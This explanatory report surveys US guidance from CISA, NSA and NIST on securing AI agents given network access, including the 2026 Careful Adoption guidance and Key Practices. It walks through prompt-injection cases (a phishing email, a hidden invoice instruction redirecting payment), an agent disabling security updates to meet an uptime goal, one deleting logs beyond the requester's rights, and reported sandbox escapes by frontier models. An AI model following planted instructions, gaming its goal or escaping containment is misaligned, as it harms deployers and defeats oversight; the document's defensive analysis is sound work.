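# US cybersecurity guidance for organisations that give AI agents network access

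## What it means to give an AI agent network access, and which US agencies advise on it

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools. An AI model chooses the actions, with little or no human direction at each step. Organisations use agents to read and answer email, search the web, change files, run programs and make payments. Almost all of this requires network access, which is the ability to reach other systems, inside the organisation or on the internet, and to send or change data there.

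Three US federal bodies publish security advice for organisations that give AI agents network access: the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In spring 2026, CISA and NSA joined the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom in issuing the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (the "Careful Adoption guidance"). In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a list of ten practices for handling agents that act outside their instructions. Much of this advice concerns the deployer, the organisation that uses an agent in its own systems, rather than the company that developed the model or sold the agent. The Careful Adoption guidance calls the deployer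 the "operator".

### How an agent works

Most agents are built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model cannot open a file or send an email on its own. A person reads a chatbot's output and decides what to do about it, whereas in an agent, other software acts on the output. NIST, NSA and CISA call this software "scaffolding". It connects the model to tools, which are pieces of code that each do a specific job, such as querying a database or sending a message.

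The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors also list external data sources, memory and planning workflows as parts of an agent. Memory is stored text that the scaffolding can retrieve in a later step or session. An agent also needs credentials, the secret keys or tokens that prove to a mail server or payment system that a request comes from an account with permission to make it.

The parts run in a loop, which starts with an event such as a user's request or an incoming email. The scaffolding then assembles a long text containing the designer's standing instructions, the goal, descriptions of the available tools, anything relevant from memory, and the new material. The model processes this text and outputs either a final answer or a request to use a tool, with the tool's name and input values. If the model requests a tool, the scaffolding attaches the credential, makes the call,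 adds the result to the text, and runs the model again. A simple task may take three turns of the loop and a long one several hundred. Some agents also start other agents, called sub-agents, to do parts of the job.

In this design the model has no direct access to the network. Each action it requests goes through ordinary code, which can refuse it, log it or hold it for a person to review. This code is the deployer's main means of controlling the agent, and much of the agencies' advice is about how to use it. The design also has a weakness, because the model receives all its input as one body of text. No current model can reliably separate the designer's instructions from the contents of a stranger's email.

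Companies have for decades given software credentials to act over networks unattended. An engineer can read a script that pays invoices every Friday and find out which of its permissions it will ever use. An AI agent, however, gets a loosely worded goal, such as "minimise downtime for this server" (an example from the Careful Adoption guidance), and works out the steps as it goes. It may take different steps even when the prompt looks identical, because the model's output is partly random. A deployer therefore has to assume that an agent may some day use any permission it holds.

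### What a network connection changes

An AI agent working on copies of files on a machine with no network connection can waste time and ruin the copies. Only the people who set it up can give it text, and they can throw the results away.

Once the agent can reach a network, text written by other people can steer it. In an attack called prompt injection, the agent reads material such as an email or web page and follows text in it as an instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors describe an attacker who hides instructions in a phishing email, so that an agent monitoring the mailbox downloads malware. The attacker needs only the email address, not a password or a flaw in the mail server. Web search creates the same risk because each page the agent retrieves becomes part of the model's input.

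An agent can cause harm without an attacker. A chatbot's mistake is wrong text on a screen, but an agent can mistakenly delete a record, message the wrong supplier or make a payment, in a system whose owner may not know that an agent was involved. The unauthorised actions that NIST, NSA and CISA consider include financial transactions, contact with outside parties and the movement of physical machinery. An agent can also cause harm without obviously malfunctioning, by meeting its goal as written. The Careful Adoption guidance describes an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require reboots.

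The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors warn that agents can outpace the people who monitor them, and that some tools run outside the part of the system that the deployer monitors. In a modest hypothetical case, an agent makes one tool call every three seconds, or 1,200 an hour, while a reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each call can check 120 an hour. Keeping up with that one agent would take ten full-time reviewers, and most organisations adopt agents to save labour. The deployer therefore has to decide in advance which actions will wait for human review.

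### The procurement agent

The Careful Adoption guidance describes a hypothetical organisation that deploys an agent to manage procurement approvals and vendor correspondence autonomously. To reduce friction, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract repositories. Staff evaluate these permissions only once, at deployment. Over time, other agents in the organisation come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs and trust its actions without checking them. The procurement agent's workflow also includes a minor tool that the organisation regards as low-risk.

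The agencies give no product name, sums of money or network diagram, but an ordinary run might go like this. A supplier emails an invoice. The scaffolding passes the message to the model, which requests the matching contract and then the purchase record from the finance system. Both agree with the invoice, so the model requests an approval and then a confirmation email to the supplier. The run involves four tool calls across three systems, and it starts with text from outside the organisation.

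Three ideas from general computer security, all older than AI agents, recur in nearly all the advice on such an agent. One is least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task requires, for only as long as the task requires it. The procurement agent, for instance, has to read contracts but probably doesn't need to be able to rewrite them. Another is zero trust, a design in which the system authenticates and authorises every request, wherever on the network it comes from. Under this design, the other agents could not trust what the procurement agent tells them merely because it is inside the same organisation.

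An allowlist is a list of permitted destinations, tools or commands, and the system refuses everything else. A deny list blocks known bad destinations and allows the rest, which is a weak defence against a program that can try routes nobody thought to list. NIST, NSA and CISA therefore recommend a strict allowlist for an agent's network access "where possible". These measures limit what the model can do after it follows a planted instruction, but they don't stop it from following one. That limit matters because the agencies say controls on an agent's inputs provide only partial protection.

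### Which agency does what

CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, has the widest audience. It advises companies, state and local governments, hospitals, utilities and anyone else who reads its publications. It can also issue directives that federal civilian agencies must follow.

NSA is an intelligence agency that also has a defensive role. It describes this role as preventing and eradicating threats to national security systems, with a focus on the defence industrial base, the companies that supply the military (NSA, 2026). National security systems are, roughly, government systems that carry classified information or serve military or intelligence purposes. They are governed separately, and in Executive Order 14409, published in June, President Trump gave the Committee on National Security Systems 30 days to prioritise the systems' cyber defence (Federal Register, 2026). NSA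 addresses its advice on AI agents to all organisations that use them, including those outside defence.

NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, writes standards and measures things. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), its topic page on AI, lists its AI work as research, testing and evaluation, guidelines and standards, and applying best practices. NIST has no inspectors and does not punish anyone. It has influence because government bodies and large companies often base their own rules on its documents.

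A small centre within NIST works on advanced AI. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), from early November, described a tiny division with no permanent leader, which had stopped publishing its research and whose staff were reporting to the White House. The centre did release a draft for public comment later that month, but organisations waiting for the centre to refine its advice on agents have some reason to doubt the timetable.

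The agencies' remits overlap, and no single agency is in charge of AI security. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the Congressional Research Service's explanation of the June order for Congress, lists NSA, CISA, NIST, the Treasury and the Defense Department as jointly writing one voluntary framework, under which AI companies would disclose their models to the government. The overlap extends beyond the US, since the Australian agency led the Careful Adoption guidance and NSA announced that it was joining.

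### Requests, guidance, catalogues and directives

These agencies issue several kinds of document that look alike on a website but differ considerably in what readers are expected to do.

A request for information is a set of questions that an agency publishes before it has settled what to advise, and anybody may answer. CAISI issued one on the security of AI agents in January 2026. It contains nothing for a deployer to comply with. A draft for comment comes at a later stage, when the agency has written something and asks for criticism of it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the November announcement from CAISSI, is a draft for comment.

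Voluntary guidance is final advice with no penalty for not following it. The Careful Adoption guidance and the Key Practices are both voluntary. Some of the wording can sound like a legal requirement, as when the Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors conclude that governance, monitoring and human oversight are "not optional safeguards but essential prerequisites". This is the agencies' opinion of what is prudent, and they add a disclaimer that the material is general and is not legal advice.

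NIST's main control catalogue, Special Publication 800-53, lists more than a thousand numbered safeguards for information systems, such as least privilege (AC-6). An organisation selects the safeguards that suit each system. The catalogue is binding only where a law, policy or contract requires its use.

A binding directive is an order from CISA to civilian federal agencies that sets deadlines. A 2021 directive required those agencies to fix listed software flaws by set dates. Directives do not bind private companies or cover national security systems, although CISA often urges companies to follow them.

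### From "AI" to "super intelligence"

The spring 2026 document refers to "agentic AI" and the October 2026 one to "SI agents", but the technology is the same. The wording changed after President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Trump had proposed the name at the UN General Assembly the week before, saying that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the only consultation the order cites is a poll of his social media followers, in which 65% of more than 50,000 votes favoured "super" over "superior" intelligence.

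The order covers correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, but not statutes. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order defines super intelligence using the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. This is far broader than the AI industry's usual meaning of "superintelligence", a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability, so an "SI agent" in a federal document may be a simple program, such as one that sorts mail.

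Agencies have adopted the new term at different speeds. NIST had retitled its topic page by the following day. NSA's AI Security Center became the Super Intelligence Security Center, and the Key Practices carry both that name and CAISSI's. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) reported in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* that an internal cable extended the change to emails, speeches and official titles but preserved legal language and historical records. In early December, Giella still found both terms on several departments' websites.

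For deployers, the change of term mostly makes it harder to find guidance and match it with other documents. Agencies do not have to rewrite guidance they have already issued, so the Careful Adoption guidance still uses "AI". Dickey warns in *AI by any other name?* that organisations may meet "SI" in federal material while state laws, contracts, vendor questionnaires and their own policies still use "AI". California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "AI" whatever Washington does. A search for federal advice on agents has to include both terms.

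## Whether agents needed new federal guidance, and what the agencies issued

At the start of 2026, NIST's publications on AI security dealt mostly with AI models in general: how attackers fool them, how developers should build them and how organisations should manage the risks. In January, NIST asked the public whether organisations that run agents needed anything more. By December, the agencies had issued three documents giving advice. Only the Careful Adoption guidance has ordinary deployers among its main readers. The Key Practices are mostly for companies that train and test agents, and a November alert from CISA is about attackers who use agents.

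### The January request for information

NIST published its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) on 8 January in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. CAISI, the AI centre within NIST, ran the request and accepted answers until 9 March. It particularly sought answers from companies that develop agents, organisations that deploy them and computer security researchers. NIST (2026) said in a separate notice the answers would inform voluntary guidelines.

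CAISI considered only agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves, for instance by sending a payment. It excluded chatbots and the use of agents to attack other people's systems. It concentrated on risks that come from the AI model, rather than security problems that agents share with all software, such as a flawed login system. An attacker can use prompt injection while the agent works, or tamper beforehand with the data from which the model learns ("data poisoning"). Someone can also build a backdoor into the model, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Even a model that nobody has tampered with may do damage by pursuing its goal in a way its designers did not intend.

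CAISI grouped its questions under five headings. On threats, it asked which are unique to agents, how they vary with the way an organisation deploys the agent, and whether they discourage adoption. On security practices, it asked which controls work and how mature they are. On assessment, it asked how to judge the security of a particular agent, and what a model's developer should tell the companies that build on the model. On deployment environments, it asked how to restrict and monitor an agent's surroundings and how to reverse its unwanted actions. The last heading covered research, the role of government and the approaches of other countries. Under security practices, CAISI also raised the central issue of whether existing cybersecurity best practices "may not be appropriate" for agents in some ways.

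Wallsten and Lam (2026) counted more than 80 substantive comments in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a survey of the filings for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. Google, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, JPMorgan Chase and Lockheed Martin submitted comments, as did trade associations, think tanks and university groups. The filings' reference numbers run past 500, so the total, including brief or off-topic comments, may have been several times higher.

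In the spring, NIST published its own digest of the responses, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). Respondents widely agreed that agents present new threats, that security worries hold back adoption, and that basic cybersecurity principles still apply to agents but need adapting. They wanted the government to explain how to put security measures into practice, help organisations share information and promote standards.

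Respondents' agreement that agents face novel threats is weaker evidence than it looks. CAISI asked for threats "distinct from those affecting traditional software systems", and an organisation that believed there were none had little reason to write. Many respondents also sell products that would meet the need they describe. Their agreement that old principles should be adapted is more persuasive, because those who agreed include companies and trade associations that would rather not have new rules.

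### The standards initiative

On 17 February, with almost three weeks of the comment period left, CAISI launched a programme to develop technical standards for agents. According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, the programme aims to ensure that people can adopt agents with confidence, and that agents act securely for their users and work smoothly with other systems. ANSI, which coordinates private standard-setting in the US, describes three parts of the programme in *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). NIST would help industry write standards and promote US leadership in international standards bodies. It would support open-source protocols, which are shared communication rules that anyone may use and help maintain. It would also research the security and identity of agents.

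The same month, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), part of NIST, held a separate consultation on identity. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NCCoE asks how agents differ from other software, which standards for managing identity and access already exist, and how these might have to change.

The initiative was aimed at companies and standards bodies. It gave deployers nothing to apply immediately, though NIST promised research and guidelines "in the coming months". The resulting standards could eventually determine how a procurement agent proves to a supplier's server whom it represents. The timing suggests that NIST had decided agents needed some standards of their own before the answers were in.

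### The May guidance and workshop

CISA announced the Careful Adoption guidance on 1 May. Six agencies, led by the Australian Signals Directorate, wrote it for government, industry and operators of critical infrastructure such as power and water. NIST was not one of the six. The agencies divided their recommendations into parts on designing, developing, deploying and operating agents, and marked each part with the readers who need it most.

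The agencies' main advice is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. Organisations should start small and give an agent more freedom as they learn how it behaves. The first recommendation in CISA's notice to subscribers (2026) is to align the management of agents' risks with the cybersecurity frameworks an organisation already uses.

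On 14 May, NIST held a workshop on incidents involving the most capable AI models, which mostly concerned developers. The workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish formal reports of an incident to a government body from the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society.

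### The Key Practices after a summer of escapes

Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that their models had escaped from sandboxes and hacked real organisations (Johnson 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). A sandbox is a test environment meant to isolate whatever runs inside it. Many of the companies' researchers thought that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have occurred.

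The Key Practices followed on 16 October. NIST, NSA and CISA wrote them for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but noted that the practices "may also apply to deployers". A company that buys an agent to process invoices is therefore outside the main audience. It will find useful advice, but has to work out for itself which parts suit its level of risk.

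The agencies mainly advise organisations to prepare for an agent that breaks out of its limits on its own initiative, so that staff can detect, stop and report it. They tell organisations to design their security on the expectation that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". This differs considerably from ordinary practice, because companies plan for dishonest employees and buggy software, but few have had to plan for purchased software that searches for weaknesses in their security.

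Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the practices leave the organisations that agents break into "dangerously exposed". The agencies do ask operators to coordinate with affected parties and to open a channel for reports from outsiders. But they wrote the practices for operators, not for organisations that find someone else's agent in their systems.

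The agencies also listed areas for future work, including a way to score incident severity and using AI to test the defences of critical systems. Apart from that list, neither CISA nor NSA appears to have said publicly whether more guidance on deploying agents is coming.

### The November alert

On 30 November CISA issued an alert, with a contribution from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, on what it calls agentic offensive frameworks, software packages that use AI agents to automate stages of a cyberattack. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) names five, including ARTEX and PentAGI, and reports "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations.

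CISA tells defenders that attackers' techniques and targets have not changed, but that the tools let attackers work faster, go after more organisations and try more routes into each one. It therefore recommends familiar defences: connecting fewer systems directly to the internet, installing security updates promptly, using login methods that resist phishing, applying least privilege, dividing networks into segments, keeping logs in a protected place and rehearsing incident response. The next day, the FBI promoted its own six-step programme, Countershift, according to *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026).

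The alert is for everyone who defends a network, including organisations that have never used an agent, and it does not cover how to deploy one. It is still worth reading for deployers, partly because the systems their agents use now face quicker attacks. CISA also advises watching for high-volume bursts of activity and for outgoing traffic that departs from a system's normal pattern, and a deployer's own agent could easily produce both. Security staff who don't know what their agent normally does will probably either chase false alarms or learn to ignore real ones.

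### The case for relying on existing frameworks

The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors write that AI systems "are fundamentally IT systems". They run on software and hardware, operate over networks and face many of the same threats as other IT. The agencies conclude that organisations should manage an agent's security within their established frameworks and not as a separate discipline. The premise is true but isn't enough to support the conclusion, because an IT system can have properties that no one considered when writing the framework.

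The argument is persuasive mainly because many security controls work regardless of why an agent takes an action. For example, a firewall that allows connections only to servers on an allowlist will stop a procurement agent from sending contracts to any other server, whether the cause is a programming error, a planted instruction or a misunderstood goal.

Many respondents to NIST reasoned this way. Wallsten and Lam found that respondents most often recommended combining least privilege with isolation of the agent and control over its actions as it runs. Several companies wanted at least one layer of fixed rules outside the model. Two think tanks cited research in which attackers who adapted their methods got past defences against prompt injection and similar attacks more than 90% of the time. If that is typical, organisations can't count on the model to refuse, and the familiar controls around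 it matter more than they do for ordinary software.

Supporters of existing frameworks can add that organisations mostly get into trouble by neglecting things they already know. According to the OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026), the most pressing threat is people lending agents their own passwords and access tokens, rather than a new kind of attack. Members of the foundation, which maintains technical standards for proving identity online, report that private equity firms have given AI assistants access to email and files through a partner's account to research acquisitions, and that insurers have agents deciding claims while logged in as human adjusters. The foundation gives no names or figures, so these reports show that the practice exists but not how common it is. The summer's escapes also fit the pattern of neglect,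 since cybersecurity experts told Johnson's publication that the test environments had lacked technical controls and outside monitoring.

CISA's November alert concerned attackers' agents, so it does not show whether organisations' own agents needed new guidance, even though it recommended old defences against a new AI threat. An organisation wants an attacker's agent to have no access, so it can keep that agent out by the same means as any other intruder. But it deliberately gives its own agent access, and then has to make sure that the agent uses it properly. CAISI had excluded attackers' use of agents from its request for information, presumably because the problems differ.

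The last premise is about duplicated effort. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors argue that as organisations build AI into their business, the distinction between AI and other security risks disappears. Separate programmes for each would then cover the same servers and accounts. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, makes a related point about legislation (CCIA 2026). It argues that voluntary frameworks and consumer protection law already provide a baseline, that new laws should address only demonstrated gaps, and that overlapping laws could stifle innovation.

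The most common position in the filings was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks. Amazon, Microsoft and several trade groups asked it to write supplements on agents instead of starting a parallel framework. This is a sensible request, but in making it they conceded that the current frameworks are not enough as they stand.

### The case that agents break the old assumptions

Security frameworks have generally been designed for two kinds of actor, people and programs. A person has an account, works at human speed and can be held accountable. A program follows fixed instructions, so engineers can test it and expect it to behave consistently. The argument for new guidance is that an agent is neither, and that some controls rely on the distinction between the two. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors partly accept this in the same document that calls AI systems IT systems,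 writing that governance designed for people does "not always translate effectively" to autonomous agents.

*Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a version of the submission from the AI search company Perplexity, says that agents change core assumptions about "code-data separation, authority boundaries, and execution predictability". Prompt injection exploits the lack of separation between instructions and data, and an agent's actions are hard to predict because it works out its own steps. Authority is also blurred because an agent may act for several people with one set of permissions, whereas ordinary software usually keeps each user's permissions clearly separate.

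Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026), in *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, a submission from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, set out what this does to the routine work of a security team:

- **Specification.** Developers can define ordinary software by explicit rules and test its decision points. An agent's behaviour comes from billions of numerical parameters, so nobody can specify it fully or test every case.
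- **Tracing.** Engineers can trace a fault in ordinary software to particular lines of code. An agent has no such lines to inspect for the cause of a bad decision.
- **Detection.** A compromised program typically leaves evidence that investigators can examine. A compromised agent may just produce slightly wrong work.
- **Patching.** A developer can correct a flaw in code and confirm by testing that it is gone. Retraining a model may reduce a weakness, but it is difficult to confirm that the fix holds in other situations.

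Hayum and colleagues accept that many of the underlying questions are old ones, such as who has access and whether inputs are safe. But they argue that organisations now have to trust a system's judgement as well as its execution, and that the field has no mature framework for doing so. Without one, they expect organisations either to adopt agents too cautiously or to press on until a serious breach forces a disruptive correction. In *Assessing Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence*, a post for the Computing Community Consortium, Mackoul (2026) likewise calls the problem in many ways "fundamentally different" from past cybersecurity challenges.

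The developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, agrees. Its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) calls traditional approaches insufficient and finds "significant gaps" in guidance on how to grant agents access to tools, how they should operate in complex environments and how several agents should interact securely. The forum's member companies would benefit from the government research it recommends, but it also describes prompt injection as an unsolved weakness of large language models, which companies don't usually admit about their own products.

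New guidance is necessary only if an existing control fails because of something unusual about agents. Lent passwords are a poor example, because the remedy is the old one of giving every actor its own account. The definition of an incident is a better one. According to Wallsten and Lam, Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that the existing federal definitions don't fit an agent that causes harm while using authorised access. These definitions centre on damage to an information system or a breach of its rules, but an agent that makes an unauthorised payment, or writes to an outsider without permission, may leave every computer intact. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA filled this gap with a separate category, the "control incident", in which the AI system is the source of the trouble and need not have harmed any other computer.

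### Whether the two positions conflict

Conventional security controls and measures specific to agents mostly concern different layers of the system. The Frontier Model Forum says that conventional controls can govern the environment in which an agent operates and the tools it can use, but that the model and the software built around it carry risks those controls were not designed for. The Careful Adoption guidance has a similar structure. An appendix lists what an organisation should have in place before it introduces any agent, such as strong authentication, temporary credentials and a tested incident plan. Nearly all of it would suit an ordinary web application. The body of the guidance adds measures that would make little sense for older software, such as checking an agent's current objectives against an approved list. It also recommends describing tools in neutral language, because models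 more often choose a tool with a persuasive description.

A hypothetical attack on the procurement agent illustrates the division. A supplier's invoice contains a hidden instruction to send all current contracts to an outside address. The agent follows the instruction, but the network blocks the connection because the address is not on the allowlist. Existing controls therefore prevent the leak, even though the model failed completely.

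Suppose the hidden instruction is to approve this invoice and pay it into a new bank account. Every permission check passes, because the agent is allowed to approve invoices and the bank's server is on the allowlist for its daily work. To stop the payment, someone or something has to notice that it is wrong. Careful finance departments have long guarded against this by confirming changes of bank details by telephone. But that control comes from accounting rather than network security, and the deployer has to build it into the agent's work before the invoice arrives.

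An agent may have permissions that the person instructing it lacks. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors describe a hypothetical agent that installs security updates and can write to any file on the company's devices. An employee outside the IT department asks it to apply an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow this and nothing checks whether the employee's do. Access control is one of the oldest parts of computer security, and in principle it covers this case, since the system should check the person who asked as well as the agent that acts. But the tools for doing so are incomplete. The OpenID Foundation notes that if a request passes from a person through three agents to a service, current access tokens do not cleanly record the chain, and the service may see only the last agent. The foundation concludes that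 many identity practices apply directly to agents, some need adapting, and others expose gaps that require new standards. One remedy it proposes, OpenID Federation, is its own standard, but its account of the gap doesn't depend on that remedy.

One disagreement remains, over how much an agent should be allowed to do when only the outer controls limit it. Hayum and colleagues point out that two agents built on the same model can carry very different risks, depending on what they read and what they can change. An agent that sorts public documents in an isolated folder needs little beyond ordinary security, because the worst it can do is sort them badly. An agent that pays suppliers needs the same permissions that make it dangerous, so least privilege cannot remove them. The advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks therefore makes it reasonable for the six agencies to rely so heavily on existing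 frameworks. A deployer that follows this advice can also rely on them, but one that gives its agent more consequential work, as the insurers in the OpenID Foundation's account have done, needs guidance on supervising the agent's decisions. That guidance is the least developed part of what the agencies have published.

### Voluntary advice or binding rules

Some people think the content of the guidance matters less than whether anyone has to follow it. The OpenID Foundation's submission partly supports this, perhaps unintentionally. Its members have seen access tokens for agents that stay valid for four months, though the foundation recommends minutes for most operations. Identity teams report getting days, rather than months, to connect an agent to company systems, and the quickest way is to reuse an old key. The people involved presumably know better, so another voluntary document might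 not change what they do.

In *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security* (2026), the OpenID Foundation warns that teams will cut corners if security requirements are too burdensome, and asks for guidance that points to practical standards instead of prescriptive mandates. CCIA wants the government to define the safety outcomes it requires without dictating how companies build agents, and to favour secure products in its own purchasing. The *NIST RFI Response* from the Future of Life Institute, a civil-society group, draws on a wider range of remedies, including legal and institutional ways of keeping appropriate human control over agents.

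Wallsten and Lam doubt that the choice is as clear-cut as it sounds, because voluntary frameworks "rarely stay voluntary in effect". A court may treat a NIST standard as the measure of reasonable care, a government buyer may write it into contracts, and an insurer may ask about it before offering cover. Wallsten and Lam also raise a problem that most respondents ignored. If NIST adopts one company's design for identifying agents, every competitor will have to build to it, and that company will gain a lasting advantage even though the standard is voluntary.

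## Finding the existing frameworks that apply to an agent

The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors want organisations to manage an agent's security within established frameworks, but give little help in choosing one. Their further reading list has 31 entries from government agencies, standards bodies and industry groups, but omits NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and the SP 800-53 control catalogue, which many US organisations already use. NIST, NSA and CISA do refer to the Cybersecurity Framework throughout the Key Practices.

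The Cybersecurity Framework is the sensible place for most deployers to start, because it covers a whole security programme and somebody in the organisation probably knows it already. The other documents add detail it lacks.

### The Cybersecurity Framework and its AI profile

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0, published in 2024, lists 106 outcomes that a security programme should achieve, grouped under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. Each outcome has a code. For example, PR.AA-05 means that the organisation sets access permissions by policy, enforces and reviews them, and applies least privilege. NIST lets each organisation decide how to achieve the outcomes. The organisation records which ones it achieves now and which it wants to achieve, then plans how to close the gap.

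Under Govern, the procurement agent's deployer would name the manager who accepts the risk of letting the agent approve payments. Witte (2026), in *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, a NIST draft, puts governance at the centre of all risk management, so that senior leaders supply oversight and resources. Under Identify, the deployer would add the agent, its tools and its credentials to the organisation's inventory. Under Respond, the deployer would use SP 800-61r3, NIST's guide to incident response. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists an update of that guide as future work.

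The CSF's weakness is that its wording is general. PR.AA-05 could apply to agents but doesn't mention them, so a company can truthfully report that it achieves PR.AA-05 because it reviews its employees' permissions every quarter, even while its procurement agent keeps access to every contract on file.

NIST is writing a supplement to the CSF that goes through its outcomes with AI systems in mind. The preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), was open for comment until the end of January 2026. It has three focus areas: securing the AI systems an organisation uses, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. A deployer mostly needs the first, which covers uses as different as power-grid load balancing and customer service, according to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft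 of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*.

NIST will use comments on the current draft of its *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) to prepare what the document calls the "initial public draft". NIST has since renamed the project, and the project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, lists its status as "Reviewing Comments". A final version is therefore at least one more draft away, and a deployer should treat the current draft as a source of ideas.

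### The SP 800-53 control catalogue

A CSF outcome describes a result, while a control in SP 800-53 describes something to do. NIST sorts the controls into 20 families, such as access control (AC) and risk assessment (RA). A number in brackets marks an enhancement, an optional addition to a control. Many controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as how often to review accounts.

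Organisations apply only part of the catalogue. An organisation first rates its system low, moderate or high impact, based on how much harm would follow if the system failed or leaked data. A companion volume, SP 800-53B, gives a starting set of controls for each level, with nearly 300 in the moderate set. The organisation then adds, removes and adjusts controls to suit the system, which NIST calls tailoring. Federal agencies must use the catalogue, and FedRAMP, the government's approval programme for cloud services, builds on it.

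Some controls apply to agents unchanged. Least privilege (AC-6) already covers "processes acting on behalf of users", which include agents. Others, such as input validation (SI-10), fit badly. Under SI-10, a system checks that incoming data has the expected form, so it can reject an invoice number that contains letters. But a hidden instruction in the invoice's notes field would pass, because it is written in ordinary English, which the field accepts. An auditor could therefore confirm that a deployer has implemented SI-10 correctly and learn almost nothing about the deployer's exposure to prompt injection.

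### Zero trust and the AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's SP 800-207, published in 2020, describes zero trust. It separates the component that decides whether to allow a request, called the policy decision point, from the component that enforces the decision. The policy decision point bases its decision on who is asking, what device they are using and which rules apply. The enforcing component sits in front of the mail server or database and allows or blocks the request. This arrangement suits agents well because each tool call is a separate request that the system can check.

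SP 800-207 also warns that an attacker might induce a software agent to perform a task that the attacker has no right to perform, and it calls the authentication of such agents an open issue. The warning is about programs that administer a network, but it applies equally to one that pays suppliers. The design in SP 800-207 can't judge whether a permitted request, such as the approval of an invoice, makes sense.

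NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), from 2023, covers safety, reliability, privacy and fairness as well as security. NIST describes it as a way to bring such "trustworthiness considerations" into the design, use and evaluation of AI. Its four functions are Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Under Map, the deployer of the procurement agent would write down what the agent is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Under Measure, the deployer might check whether the agent wrongly rejects invoices from small suppliers more often than from large ones, which a security framework would not prompt it to do.

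The AI RMF contains no technical controls, so working through it does not by itself secure an agent. The AI RMF is also easily confused with NIST's older Risk Management Framework, SP 800-37, which is the procedure for choosing, implementing and assessing SP 800-53 controls for any information system. NIST says organisations can use the two frameworks together.

### Earlier advice from NSA and CISA

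In April 2024, NSA, CISA, the FBI and agencies from four allied countries published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*. It is for organisations that run an externally developed model on their own premises or in a private cloud. Most of the advice is about protecting the AI system from outsiders by securing the servers, checking the model before using it, restricting access to its interfaces and guarding its weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour.

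That was a reasonable priority when the typical AI system answered questions. The 2024 guidance helps much less with an AI system that is an insider with its own permissions. A deployer that hosts its own model should still read it, but one that rents an agent from a vendor cannot carry out much of it because the vendor holds the servers and the weights.

CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate led a second document, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, in December 2025. Operational technology is the equipment that controls physical processes, such as pumps, turbines and assembly lines. The agencies advise operators to learn how AI fails, consider whether they need it, set up governance, and keep human oversight and safe fallbacks. They prefer designs that send data out of the control network for analysis, so that the AI system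 doesn't need standing access to that network. They also advise against letting large language models make safety decisions. This guidance is relevant to a water company whose procurement agent can reach the stock system at a treatment plant, but not to an office that buys stationery.

### Control overlays

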